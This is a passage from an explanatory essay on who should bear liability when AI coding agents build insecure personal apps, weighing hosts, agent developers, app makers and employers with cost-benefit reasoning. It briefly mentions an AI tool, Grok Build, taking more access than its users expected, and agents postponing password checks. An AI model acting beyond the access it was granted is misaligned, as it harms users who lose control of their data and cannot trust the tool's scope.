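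A legal tradition supports this approach. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, from a US government agency that advises on technology policy, raises the same question for AI: should those better able to identify and reduce risks bear more of the responsibility? American courts sometimes use a related test for negligence from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

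*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 tools, *P* × *L* was $5 a year for each tool. Four AI audits of an app cost about $14 at an assumed price. Even if they removed the whole risk, they would take almost three years to pay for themselves, not counting the owner's time. But a host that could halve the risk for all 10,000 tools by changing one default would prevent $25,000 in expected losses a year, so the change would be worthwhile at any annual cost below that.

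By the same test, the maker should take more care when her software stores other people's private information. If a leak of her friend's medical bills would cost him $20,000, a 1 percent annual risk of a leak is an expected loss of $200 a year, so skipping a $14 audit looks careless. Most people could also leave the bills out at no cost.

There is a good case for leaving much of the responsibility with users. A company that had to pay compensation for every failure would charge for the risk or stop offering free plans. Many people would then lose access even though their tools, such as interest calculators, could hardly hurt anyone. Strict liability could also make companies refuse requests that involve money or health, where a homemade tool may be most useful to its owner.

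People have an interest in experimenting with their own computers and making their own mistakes. The European Parliament and Council exempted non-commercial open-source software from product liability rules to avoid hampering innovation or research, and that argument is at least as strong for a program used only at home. If people may run only software that a company has approved, they have much less reason to make their own.

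On a private computer, the most serious consideration is how much control the AI company would need. To keep a laptop script safe after the agent has finished, the company would have to see the script, know what it connects to and be able to change it. Grok Build's uploads showed what can happen when a company's tool takes more access than its user expects. Many owners would reasonably prefer to accept the risk of a bad script themselves. Owners also know things that no company does, such as which relatives may see a hospital bill.

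These reasons support holding the user responsible for choices she can understand. They are much weaker for a missing database rule or a password check that the agent postponed, because flaws she doesn't know about give her no extra freedom. An agent can also protect users from some of their own bad ideas. When Deng and colleagues repeated requests that had originally asked for something unsafe, the weakest model recreated the flaw in 8 of 12 runs and the middle model in 1 of 12. The test included only four such flaws, so these rates are rough, but the difference suggests that a model can improve on an unsafe request and still let the owner decide whether to build the tool.

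It would be sensible to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The host would be responsible for its default settings and for flaws it can detect across the apps it hosts. The agent's developer would be responsible for leaving out standard protections or hiding a risk it had noticed. The app's maker would be responsible for whose data she collects, whom she invites, and ignoring a warning written so that she could understand it. An employer that lets staff build tools would have to know which tools hold customers' data.

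Current law fits this division only in part. It protects the hobbyist from commercial product rules and holds the employer responsible first when customers lose data. The friend is in the weakest position, because his clearest claim is against the person who knew least about the flaw and may have no money to pay him. Deng and colleagues advise users to treat a generated app as a prototype and not to expose it casually to real users. Until the law gives the friend a better claim, he has good reason to ask for the same caution before he hands over his bills.
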